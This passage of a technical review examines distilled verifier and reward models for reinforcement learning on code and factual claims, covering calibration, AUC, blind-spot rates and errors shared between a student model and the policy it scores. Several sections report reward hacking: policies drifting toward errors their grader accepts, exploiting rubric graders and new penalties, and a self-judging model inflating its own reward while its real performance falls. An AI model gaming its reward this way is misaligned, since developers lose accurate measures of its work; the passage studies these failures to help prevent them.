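Prakash and colleagues emphasize the last row, where UMA and DFT agree on 63 of 67 crystals. But the row above is more relevant to whether the final policy can be trusted. The average difference there is 0.026, compared with 0.016 in the last row, and is nearly three times the difference for the early policy. This could mean that training had moved the policy towards crystals that UMA predicts less accurately, but the policies also tended to generate crystals with different elements, and a few large errors account for much of the difference. With 2 disagreements out of 22, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to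 29%.

The individual results are more informative than the averages. The largest error was for a compound of cobalt and holmium from the final policy, for which UMA predicted 0.101 and DFT gave 0.283. This still counts as an agreement because both values were above the cutoff, UMA's only just. For a compound of rubidium, oxygen and fluorine, UMA predicted 0.079 and DFT gave 0.190, which turned an apparent success into a failure. Some other disagreements may not be due to errors in UMA. The largest error among the four disagreements was for a magnesium–ytterbium compound, and the databases behind the comparison treat ytterbium differently.

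In all four disagreements, UMA rated the crystal as more stable than DFT did. This pattern alone doesn't show an effect of selection, because nearly all the crystals checked had passed UMA's test. Even if UMA's errors were balanced, the DFT check could turn a pass into a failure but hardly ever the reverse. The average signed difference is a better sign of overrating, and by that measure UMA's energies were 0.010 eV per atom too low. Developers would also have to simulate a random sample of the crystals the surrogate scored badly to find out how many good ones it wrongly rejects.

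## Collecting labels, training the distilled model and testing it

The most thoroughly measured distilled model predicts whether a coding agent's changes will pass a project's tests. A coding agent is a language model that receives a bug report, searches the project's code, edits files and runs commands, often over dozens of turns. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained the student model to make this prediction from the log of the agent's attempt and the final code change.

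Running the tests takes little time compared with the attempt itself. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that an attempt took 2,308 seconds on average and that scoring it added 41 to 180 seconds, depending on the method. Building a working environment for each project, with the right software versions and suitable tests, takes more work than running the tests. Many projects have no such environment, so a student that doesn't need one can score work that the tool verifier can't.

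### Selection, AUC and calibration error

Shum and colleagues trained many versions of the student on different data and compared them in three ways. One was the *best-of-32 rate*. An agent makes 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software problems, and the rate is the share of tasks for which the student's highest-scored attempt passes the tests.

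AUC is here the chance that a passing attempt outscores a failing one, with a tie counting as half. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures whether the scores work as probabilities. Developers sort the attempts into bins by score, then compare each bin's average score with the share of its attempts that passed:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |share passed in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of attempts in bin b and n is the total. Suppose three students score the same ten attempts, five of which passed:

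| Student | Score for five attempts, four of which passed | Score for the other five, one of which passed | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Q | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.295 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

The five passing and five failing attempts form 25 pairs. Student P ranks 16 pairs correctly, ties on 8 and gets 1 wrong, so its AUC is (16 + 4)/25, or 0.80. Student Q ranks the attempts in the same order, so it has the same AUC, but its scores are too high. They miss the true pass rates by 0.19 in one bin and 0.40 in the other, and each bin holds half the attempts, so the calibration error is 0.295. Student R gives every attempt 0.5. Half of them passed, so its calibration error is 0, although it doesn't separate passing attempts from failing ones.

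For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) does not rank reward models by calibration error alone. This happened in practice in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), where much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of the agent's steps led to success, and training lowered its average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16.

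Student P has an AUC of 0.80 and perfect calibration, but it could still be useless as a reward. Suppose the five attempts it scored 0.8 were all at an easy task, and the five it scored 0.2 were all at a hard one. Every attempt at a task then has the same score, so once training subtracts the group's average, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing. Shum and colleagues pooled all 16,000 attempts to calculate AUC, so their figures include comparisons between attempts at different tasks, which reinforcement learning never uses. Developers should also calculate AUC separately for each prompt that has both right and wrong answers, then average the results.

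### Collecting and splitting the outputs

Most of the outputs should come from the policy that the student will score, sampled as in training, with the same settings and several answers to each prompt. Developers can pick some cases because the student is unsure about them, as with simulator queries, but the test set should be a random sample, or the measured error rates will be wrong.

Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 attempts from three models and ended up with about 100,000 usable ones. Many of the others were incomplete, were full of faulty tool calls, or were surplus failures, meaning more failures than the dataset needed. A cost estimate has to include the unused attempts, since developers can't tell that a failure is surplus until they have run the tests.

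All the outputs for a prompt should be on the same side of the split between training and test data. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) reserved a fifth of its software issues, with every attempt at them, for testing. A looser split can make a scorer look better than it is. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tuned checklists for scoring unfinished attempts, then evaluated them on new pairings of the same attempts. The checklists agreed with the tests on 73% of those pairs, but on only 61% of pairs from attempts that a policy made later, during training. The policy had changed by then, so the split probably explains only part of the drop.

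### Unsettled verdicts

Search-based verifiers often return "not enough information", and the developer has to decide what the student should learn from it. VeriScore counts such claims as unsupported, and Li and colleagues dropped them. Another option is to keep the verdict as a third label. The student then gives each claim three probabilities, and the reward can be

r = p(supported) + v × p(unsettled)

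The developer sets v between 0 and 1. A value of 0 reproduces VeriScore's rule, and a higher value penalizes obscure claims less. Developers can change v later without relabeling the claims, provided they didn't merge the labels at the start. An evidence-reading student needs unsettled examples anyway, so that it keeps relying on its documents.

Software tests have a similar problem. If every attempt at a task fails, the task may be too hard, or its tests may reject correct solutions. Shum and colleagues dropped all such tasks, as well as incomplete attempts. This removes many bad labels but also the hardest tasks, so the student is trained on few of the mistakes that a policy makes when a task is too hard for it.

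Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a judge built by the company they work for. They adjusted its scores using math problems of mixed difficulty, but found that it was overconfident on hard problems. On problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge's average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right.

### Class balance

In Hu and Chong's test set, 66% of attempts passed, so a model that approved everything would be 66% accurate. Their student model was also 66% accurate after its first stage of training, but it was more useful because it correctly rejected 62% of the failures and approved 67% of the successes.

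Shum and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the ratio of passing to failing attempts. They tested each student on attempts by the Flash version of Qwen3-Coder, which passed 52% of the time, and the Max version, which passed 67%.

| Passing to failing | Share passing | AUC, Flash | Calibration error, Flash | AUC, Max | Calibration error, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
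| 2:1 | 67% | 0.805 | 0.080 | 0.755 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.782 | 0.132 | 0.734 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 33% | 0.789 | 0.235 | 0.736 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 20% | 0.789 | 0.185 | 0.742 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 11% | 0.778 | 0.349 | 0.738 | 0.541 |

The ratio had little effect on AUC, but calibration error varied more than fourfold. A likely reason is that the student also learns how common success is in its training data. If only 11% of those attempts passed, it will underestimate how often a policy with a 67% pass rate succeeds. The 1:2 students did worse than the 1:4 students, so this can't be the whole explanation.

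Developers can correct this kind of pessimism without retraining by converting the score to odds and multiplying by the ratio of the real odds of passing to the odds in the training data. For a student trained at 1:8 and used on Max, where the real odds are about 2:1, the multiplier is 2 ÷ (1/8), or 16. A score of 0.2 means odds of 1/4, which become 4, so the corrected score is 0.8. The correction keeps the scores in the same order, so AUC doesn't change. A skewed ratio may therefore do less harm than the table suggests.

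Agnihotri and Kapoor used a more flexible correction:

r = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, and σ converts the result back to a probability. Fitting a and b to 1,024 labeled answers from other models gave a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, which turns a raw score of 0.5 into 0.36. About 100 labels are often enough. Refitting the correction on 100 code examples reduced calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

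### Choosing an output form

SWE-RM's prompt asks whether the agent resolved the request, and training teaches the model to answer with a single YES or NO token. Its score comes from the log-probabilities of the two tokens, l_y for YES and l_n for NO:

r = exp(l_y) / (exp(l_y) + exp(l_n))

The exponentials turn the log-probabilities back into probabilities, so r is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. If the model gives YES a probability of 0.63, NO 0.27 and all other tokens 0.10, the score is 0.63/0.90, or 0.70. This method needs no new layer, and the model writes only one token. It also gives a graded score, even though every training label was either pass or fail.

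VeriFastScore's scoring head failed, but Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge uses one successfully. On answers from the policy being trained, the judge's AUC was 0.956, against 0.943 for token probabilities from the same 27-billion-parameter base model. The judge also had extra training in making decisions, so this comparison doesn't show that heads are better. When they fitted a new head to the base model without that training, it did worse on three of four benchmarks.

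Hu and Chong's student model writes an analysis before its verdict, which lets a person check its reasoning. To produce examples, GPT-5.5 compared a passing and a failing attempt at the same issue and explained each outcome. Hu and Chong trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate 10,390 of these explanations, then used reinforcement learning on about 109,000 more attempts. The model received a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the tests and −1 otherwise.

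Before training, the Qwen3 model caught only 51 of 14,704 failures. After training, the student caught 64% of them and recognized 85% of the successes, for an overall accuracy of 78%. The reinforcement learning took 533 hours on 128 Huawei processors, whereas training SWE-RM on about 100,000 examples took 20 hours on four H100 nodes. Hu and Chong have not yet compared their student with a one-token version or used it as a reward, so it isn't clear how much the extra computation helps. A written yes or no also gives many attempts the same reward. The token probability is therefore the more sensible choice for a first student.

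The student also needs a context window long enough for the whole input. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, one version of SWE-RM could score only 12.5% of the attempts. Raising the limit to 128,000 let it score 99.5% of them and increased the best-of-32 rate from 67.4% to 73.0%.

### How much data, and from which models

Students trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes picked worse attempts when they had more to choose from, because they were more likely to give a very high score to at least one failed attempt. Students trained on more than 20,000 examples generally picked better attempts as the number of attempts grew.

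Going from 25,000 to 100,000 examples improved selection only a little, but calibration and the separation between passing and failing attempts kept improving. Calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 examples to about a seventh of that with 100,000. A developer who looked only at the best-of-32 rate would have stopped collecting labels too early.

Shum and colleagues also compared training on attempts by the tested policy, by Claude Sonnet 4, and by both:

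| Source of training attempts | AUC, Flash | Calibration error, Flash | AUC, Max | Calibration error, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested policy | 0.785 | 0.148 | 0.727 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.778 | 0.113 | 0.728 | 0.145 |
| Both | 0.804 | 0.033 | 0.751 | 0.082 |

Training on attempts from both policies raised AUC by about 0.02 for each policy, but Max's best-of-32 rate was slightly higher with only its own attempts (71.0% against 70.2%). A stronger reason for mixing is that the policy changes during training, so the student will soon have to score outputs unlike those it first trained on. Relabeling during training addresses this more directly.

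### Testing on a policy the student hasn't seen

Yao and colleagues tested SWE-RM on two newer models, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen 3.6 27B, working with different agent software. When SWE-RM chose among eight attempts, Nemotron scored 61.6%, compared with 58.6% for a random choice and 76.2% for a perfect one. Qwen scored 67.6%, compared with 64.5% for a random choice and 78.6% for a perfect one. Both gains over a random choice were only about three points. In Shum and colleagues' own tests, SWE-RM gained 10.4 points on Flash and 7.6 on Max, but it chose among 32 attempts instead of eight.

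Yao and colleagues' explanation, that the student generalizes poorly to new policies and agent software, is plausible, although they were promoting a rival method. On Nemotron, SWE-RM did slightly worse with eight attempts than with four. It also gave two or more attempts the same top score on about 18% of tasks, and tied scores can't train a policy to prefer one of those attempts over another.

A student's AUC depends on the test set. Shum and colleagues measured an AUC between 0.72 and 0.78 for an older model, the SWE-Gym verifier, depending on the policy. Zeng and colleagues measured 0.61 for the same verifier on a balanced set of attempts by several models. On that set, another trained model, OpenHands Critic, scored 0.486, slightly worse than guessing.

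### Why equal selection scores gave unequal rewards

Shum and colleagues' central finding is that two early students were almost equally good at picking the best attempt, but one supported steady reinforcement learning while the other made it collapse.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Passing to failing | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Source of attempts | Several models | Another model only |
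| Source of tasks | Several collections | One collection |
| Gain from picking the best attempt | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.095 higher than B's | – |
| Calibration error | About a third of B's | – |
| Reinforcement learning | Steady improvement | Collapse |

Selection uses only the top-scoring attempt, so a student can select well even if it ranks the other 31 attempts badly. The same student can make a poor reward for reinforcement learning, which uses every score.

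Shum and colleagues attribute the collapse to both weak separation and poor calibration, but the two students differ in both, so the experiment can't show how much each mattered. Their mathematical argument for calibration assumes that training multiplies each update by the raw score, but the algorithm they used first subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Yao and colleagues prove that subtracting the average removes any error shared by all attempts in a group. A student that overrates every attempt at a task by 0.2 therefore gives the same training signal as a calibrated one.

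Agnihotri and Kapoor's results also suggest that calibration matters less than separation. Their judge had about half the calibration error of the token-probability version on the policy's own answers (0.074 against 0.141). After training, the two policies scored 76.8% and 75.5% on a math test, but with only one run of each, a difference this small could be noise. Weak separation is therefore the more likely cause of the collapse. Shum and colleagues' plots of eight randomly chosen tasks are consistent with this, because B's scores for passing and failing attempts overlapped much more than A's.

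A reward model that ranks attempts correctly can still train a policy slowly if its scores are too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the rewards for the policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The paper also shows that a reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly, so developers should measure the spread of scores on answers from the policy they plan to train. Dividing the scores by their group's standard deviation enlarges small differences but also enlarges the noise in them.

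### What the policies gained

Shum and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent with different rewards. With tests alone, it solved 51.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and with tests and SWE-RM combined, 54.8%. With SWE-RM alone, it improved faster at first but made less progress later. The combined reward was

- 1 + r if the attempt passed the tests
- −0.5 + r if the agent didn't finish
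- r otherwise

A passing attempt scores between 1 and 2 and a failing one between 0 and 1, so SWE-RM can't rank a failing attempt above a passing one. It only distinguishes between attempts with the same test result, such as by scoring which of two failures came closer. The combination saves no work, because every attempt still has to go through the tests. The extra three percentage points, or 15 of the 500 tasks, are evidence for using a student alongside its teacher.

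The runs with SWE-RM alone are better evidence on whether a reward model can replace the tests. On four other benchmarks, the resulting policy came within 1.3 points of the one trained on tests, and it scored higher on three of them. A policy trained with a poorly calibrated student solved only 12.0% of SWE-bench Live, compared with 20.4% for the policy trained with SWE-RM alone. That student, which was neither A nor B, had only 5,000 training examples and a lower AUC, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration either.

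Zeng and colleagues compared a weaker student, a stronger student and real tests, using the same starting policy for each. Their own student, Dockerless, uses SWE-RM's score formula, but it first searches the project's code for evidence and also takes a correct solution as input.

| Reward | AUC of the reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
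| DeepSWE Verifier | 0.667 | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 0.810 | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Tests | – | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

The weaker student brought no improvement on any of the three benchmarks, while Dockerless achieved more than half of the gain from using tests on two of them. The differences are small, but they fit the view that a student needs good separation before it is worth training on.

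### Why factual claims may be harder

The log of a coding attempt gives SWE-RM much of the evidence for the verdict, including which files the agent read, what error messages appeared and the results of any tests it ran. A claim about Glover Teixeira's citizenship date comes with no such evidence, so a closed-book student may not keep improving with more labels as SWE-RM did up to 100,000 examples. Li and colleagues' small gains from fine-tuning also suggest this. A student that reads evidence is more like SWE-RM, as long as its documents cover the claim.

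Students that judge code also miss errors. Of the code that Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge scored above 0.9, only 74% was correct. They point out that a model that reads code without running it can miss an unusual case that makes the code fail a hidden test.

Calibration probably matters more for factual claims than for code. SWE-RM gives each attempt one score, so an error shared by every attempt cancels when the average score is subtracted. A factuality reward combines the scores of many claims, and answers to the same prompt contain different claims. If the student scores claims about dates 0.2 too high, answers with more dates gain an advantage that remains after the average is subtracted. If the reward adds up the claim scores, overrating every claim equally favors longer answers.

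### What to measure before training the policy

Developers should take these measurements on new prompts, using outputs from the policy they plan to train:

- **Label shares:** the percentage of supported, refuted and unsettled verdicts, and the accuracy of a checker that always gives the commonest one.
- **Teacher consistency:** how often the tool verifier gives the same verdict twice, and how often people agree with it on a few hundred cases.
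- **Errors by type:** the share of false outputs that the student accepts and the share of true ones that it rejects.
- **Separation within groups:** AUC for each prompt that has both good and bad answers, averaged over prompts.
- **Spread and ties:** the variance of scores within each group, and how often two or more answers share the top score.
- **Selection:** whether the student's picks get better or worse as the choice grows from 4 answers to 32.
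- **Calibration:** calibration error overall, on hard prompts, and for each kind of claim, such as dates or names.
- **Coverage:** the share of outputs that are too long or badly formatted for the student to score.
- **New policies:** the same results for at least one model that supplied no training data.
- **Repeated errors:** the share of the policy's stable errors that the student catches, reported separately from slips.

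## Testing whether the distilled model is still independent of the policy

A test of independence needs two comparisons, one with the teacher and one with errors made by other models. If a student catches 70% of the policy's errors, the tool verifier might have caught 72% of the same errors, or 95%, so the first comparison is needed to measure how much detection was lost in distillation. The second is needed because the student might also catch 70% of every other model's errors, which would make it a mediocre checker with no special weakness for this policy.

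### The rates to compare

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, define a verifier's *blind-spot rate*, β, as the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts. If S is the student, T the tool verifier and π the policy, the rates a developer needs are

β_S(π) = P(S accepts | the claim is false and π wrote it)

β_T(π) = P(T accepts | the claim is false and π wrote it)

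β_S(o) = P(S accepts | the claim is false and another model wrote it)

The gap between β_S(π) and β_T(π) is the extra share of the policy's errors that are not penalized once the student replaces the tool. Comparing β_S(π) with β_S(o) shows whether the student misses a larger share of this policy's errors than of o's.

A lenient student has a high blind-spot rate for every model, so a developer has to set the student's cutoff before measuring that rate. The developer can choose a cutoff at which the student rejects the same share of true claims as the tool verifier, then compare the two on false claims.

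People with access to sources also need to check the claims, including a random sample of those the tool accepted, because neither checker can establish which claims are false. If the tool's verdicts define the truth, β_T(π) is zero by construction, and any error that both checkers miss is not counted. Training logs don't help either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients from a run can be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong.

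### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a policy makes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. The student shares 50 of these errors, meaning its base model usually gives the same wrong answer when asked directly. The student catches 130 of the other 150 errors but only 10 of the shared 50. The tool verifier misses 10% of the shared errors and 10% of the others.

| False claims by the policy | Number | Student accepts | Tool verifier accepts |
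|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the student shares | 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Other errors | 150 | 20 | 15 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 20 |

The student's blind-spot rate is 60/200, or 0.30, compared with 0.10 for the tool. Nearly all of the difference comes from the shared errors, since the student accepts 80% of the shared errors and 13% of the others.

Suppose training then removes every error that the student catches and leaves every error that it misses. Of the 60 that remain, 40 are shared:

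P(shared | false and accepted) = (0.80 × 0.25)/0.30 = 0.67

Shared errors have risen from 25% to 67% of the policy's errors, even though the policy has improved and now makes 60 false claims instead of 200. Rerunning the student on those 60 claims would not reveal any errors, because the student accepts all of them. Training with the tool verifier would have left 20 errors, still with 25% of them shared.

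Suppose another model also makes 200 false claims, but the student shares only 20 of them. At the same rates, the student accepts 16 of those and 24 of the other 180, so β_S(o) is 0.20. The odds of accepting an error are 0.30/0.70 for the policy and 0.20/0.80 for the other model, an odds ratio of 1.7. The student is six times as likely to accept a shared error as any other, but the odds ratio is much lower because three quarters of the policy's errors aren't shared. Developers should therefore report the shared errors separately. They can find these by asking the student's base model each question several times without showing it the claim.

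Rajput and colleagues predict that errors can't fall much below the initial error rate times the blind-spot rate, which is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%, in the example. In their simulation with a simple classifier, the prediction was 33%, but the final error rate was 25% because learning from the errors the verifier caught also fixed some of those it missed. The verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 5%.

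### Harder errors and shared errors

A student can accept more of the policy's errors than of another model's just because the policy's errors are harder to spot. Rajput and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge solutions to school math problems by Qwen2.5 models of six sizes. It accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of the 14-billion-parameter model's, with little change among the three largest. Since the verifier stayed the same, the difference came from how convincing the errors were.

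*Variation in Verification* (2025) found a similar pattern with 15 verifiers and 15 generators. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easier to detect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a verifier that caught 68% of a weak generator's errors but only 17% of a strong one's. If the policy is the strongest model in the comparison, β_S(π) will probably be the highest rate even if the student has nothing in common with the policy.

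The study of medical images by Jin and colleagues shows how to separate the two effects. Each of their six models judged wrong answers from all six, using the same prompt and without knowing which model had written them. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that, in simplified form, is

log odds of accepting a wrong answer = a + b + c

Here, a is the verifier's general leniency, b is how convincing the generator's errors are, and c applies only when the verifier and the generator are the same model. The odds ratios of 2.3 to 8.5 reported earlier are the values of e^c. To test a student, a developer can apply c whenever the student and the policy come from the same base model.

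### A base model in common

A student starts as a pretrained language model and may keep much of what it learned in pretraining even after it is trained on verdicts. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Among one-word answers to a prompt about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love", while the Llama-based models favored words about individual goals, such as "freedom". The underlying Gemma and Llama models showed the same difference before any reward training.

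To test whether more data would remove the difference, they trained reward models from both bases on the same preferences with the same settings. With 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped changing. Roughly 100,000 preferences from another dataset mostly closed it, but a Qwen-based model trained on that amount still differed from the other two. A published pair of reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 preferences, though their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

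These experiments test values, and factual errors may be harder to train away. A preference for one kind of word is a single tendency, so thousands of different labels can all help correct it. False beliefs are separate from one another, so verdicts on other claims don't supply the missing fact. This is consistent with the small gains Li and colleagues got from fine-tuning.

Choosing a different base model helps only to the extent that models from different families make different mistakes. Besides the 71 models described earlier, Kim and colleagues analyzed 349 models from a public leaderboard. When two of these models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Sharing a company added 7 percentage points to this rate, and sharing an architecture added 8. But two models of average accuracy that shared neither still gave the same wrong answer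 about 40% of the time. A different base model would therefore leave most of the overlap in place.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, directly tested how a checker's similarity to the model it checks affects the benefit of checking, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. Filtering out rejected answers improved accuracy most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked itself. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Checking helped more in math and logic than on factual questions, where judging an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving one. A distilled model that can't look anything up needs that knowledge for every claim it judges.

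In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews of the same work shared 52% to 62% of their findings when the same model wrote both, and 37% to 46% when different models did. Giving the same model a different context made no clear difference. The lower overlap between different models could partly come from their reporting different numbers of problems, so it is only rough evidence that they have different blind spots.

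None of the models in these comparisons had been trained to predict a tool's verdicts. Distillation might reduce the overlap, perhaps unevenly, by fixing errors that the labels cover and leaving the rest.

### Labels that come only from the policy

A student trained only on the policy's own claims can learn to recognize one policy's habits without getting much better at checking claims.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) measured this with a verifier of code repairs. The researchers kept the software issues the same and moved the incorrect repairs further and further from those in the training data:

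| Source of the incorrect repairs | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Kinds of edit the verifier had trained on | 91% |
| Kinds of edit left out of training | 84% |
| A generator left out of training | 79% |
| Natural mistakes by independent systems | 74% |

The blind-spot rate rose from 9% to 26%. Unfamiliarity might not explain the whole increase, because the natural mistakes may also have been subtler than the artificial ones.

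The same effect can make a student look more independent than it is. If all its labeled examples come from the policy, it may accept 9% of the policy's errors and 26% of errors from other sources. A developer could wrongly conclude that the student is especially strict on the policy's claims, when the 9% rate holds only while the policy keeps making the same kinds of mistakes. A fairer test uses claims that a later checkpoint of the policy writes in response to new prompts.

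Training data labeled from a single policy's answers also leaves out the answers that policy never gives. If the policy always writes that Teixeira became a citizen in 2023, the training set contains no claim with the right date. The student can learn from the label that the 2023 claim is false, but it has no correct claim to compare it with. The tool verifier has already found a page with the correct date, so a developer can add the corrected claim as a supported example with little extra work.

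### Training that favors what the student misses

Training can also steer the policy towards errors that an unchanged student accepts, as happened with the surrogates for simulators. Language-model graders have the same weakness.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a stronger reference panel to check whether the policy had really met the checklist items that its grader newly credited during training. With a weak grader on medical questions, the panel rejected about 39% of these items early in training. By the end, that share had risen by about 25 percentage points, and the pattern was the same for all three policy sizes. An item counted as wrong only if the panel was unanimous, so the true figures are probably higher.

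Retraining the student on the errors found may not restore its independence for long. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) listed the tricks a policy had used to raise its score, then trained a new reward model to penalize them. A policy trained with the new model exploited it too, mostly in different ways. That reward model judged the general quality of answers, which may allow more ways to cheat than a check on single facts.

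A blind-spot rate measured before training may change as the policy learns. *Checking the Checkers* notes that almost all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of outputs, and that nobody has directly measured how often a policy produces exploitable errors during training.

### One model as policy and judge

The extreme case is a policy that scores its own answers. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B to follow instructions about things like length and forbidden words, with the model judging its own answers against a checklist. Simple rules can check exactly whether an answer follows these instructions, so the researchers could compare the model's verdicts with the truth. Over 400 training steps, the model's score on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward it gave itself rose.

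Dash and colleagues give two reasons. The first, *correlated priors*, is that the answers the model writes most easily are also those it is most likely to be overconfident about when judging. The second, *gradient coupling*, is that each training update changes the writer and the judge together, so the model can raise its reward either by writing better answers or by judging more leniently, and nothing in training favors writing better answers.

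Another of their experiments helps separate gradient coupling from shared errors. It used a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge, which rules out gradient coupling. After 200 steps the policy scored 73.8%, so it had neither collapsed nor improved. Coupling therefore probably caused the collapse, and the policy learned little from a judge that shared its weaknesses. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the policy reached 82.4% in the same number of steps. But GPT-OSS-20B may be a better judge, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of shared errors alone.

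The researchers also stabilized self-judging by training the model on judgments with known answers and on its own recent outputs, and by penalizing it for yes judgments on items in failed answers. The score then rose to 77.0% in 100 steps.

A distilled student normally has its own weights, which prevents gradient coupling with the policy. Coupling could occur if a developer updated the student and the policy as one model, or used a probe on the policy's live activations as the reward. Prasad and colleagues avoided this by running their reward probes on a frozen copy of the policy. However, a frozen copy still has the policy's original gaps in knowledge, as does any student built from the same base model.

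### The case for a related student

There is also evidence that a reward model trains a policy less well when the two are unrelated. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) first had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers. The models' scores on the RewardBench 2 test predicted how well they did this, with a correlation of 0.87. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train a policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine general tests before this training.

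The benchmark was a much poorer guide here. Reward models that shared the policy's lineage and had trained on similar prompts mostly brought the policy to a score of around 60, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Results were much worse when the reward model started from a different model than the policy, and some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores didn't improve the policy at all. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from the policy's.

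This experiment is weak evidence that the student should share the policy's base model. To keep the setup simple, Malik and colleagues used only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces. Their example of a mismatch is a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which descends from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B as the Tulu policy. The two models therefore learned most of their facts from the same text, but their later training differed. The result doesn't show what would happen with a student from another model family, or that shared factual knowledge is useful in a judge.

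Those reward models also had a different task, scoring whole answers for general quality, which a model may do badly when the style is unfamiliar. A student that judges short, extracted claims is exposed to little of the policy's style. For factual checking, agreeing with the policy is harmful whenever the policy is wrong. In Dash and colleagues' longest runs with outside judges, two GPT-OSS models raised Command R7B's IFEval score by 10 to 11 points, so a judge from a different company can train a policy.

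The finding about prompts does seem relevant to a distilled verifier, but a developer can address it simply by collecting labels on the prompts that the policy will train on. Malik and colleagues recommend reusing the training recipe of a good reward model rather than the finished model. A developer can do this with a base model from another family, as long as the labeled data includes the policy's own outputs.

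Sharing a base model also does less harm when the judge looks things up. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a model can usefully check its own work if it searches for evidence about one disputed claim at a time, even though it had the same tools when it wrote the answer. Errors still go unnoticed if nobody examines the claim or the evidence can't settle it. Jin and colleagues saw a modest benefit from a similar method, in which a model stated what its answer implied about the image, then looked for that detail without seeing the answer. This overturned 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted and 12% of the right ones.

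### A reader that didn't write the answer

*Grounding Probes* offers the best evidence that a low-compute checker need not depend on which model wrote the text. Its probe reads the activations of an "observer", a separate language model that receives the source passages, the question and the finished answer. The probe estimates whether the answer contains anything the passages don't support. The researchers trained it on 15,090 answers by six models and tested it on 2,700 others. AUC was between 0.88 and 0.89 with each of four observers.

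To see how much the probe relied on having seen each model's answers, the researchers retrained it, leaving out each of the six models in turn. The average AUC hardly changed. For individual models it rose or fell by up to about 0.03, and the researchers estimated that leaving a model out probably lowers AUC by no more than about 0.02.

The result doesn't carry over fully to a distilled verifier. The labels came from people, whereas a student learns from a tool verifier that may share some of the policy's errors. The probe was also given the source text to compare against, which takes much less knowledge than judging from memory, so the small loss is weak evidence about closed-book students. All six models date from 2023, and even among those, the probe did worst on the two that made the fewest errors, GPT-4 (0.81) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.82), although GPT-4 had only 42 faulty answers in the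 test.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu, by contrast, found that all the methods they tried on the same dataset performed close to chance. Part of the gap may be due to how the probes read the activations. The observer probe averages activations over the whole answer. In preliminary tests, when its developers read a single token instead, AUC dropped to between 0.52 and 0.70.

### A test protocol

The tests below all use the same data. The policy and at least two other models answer a set of new prompts, and people check the claims in the answers against sources. Distinguishing a blind-spot rate of 30% from one of 20% takes a fairly large sample. With 200 false claims from each model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points, and with 500 it runs from about 5 to 15. If a fifth of claims are false, finding 500 false ones requires checking about 2,500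 claims per model. Claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so the true intervals are somewhat wider.

#### Swap the base model

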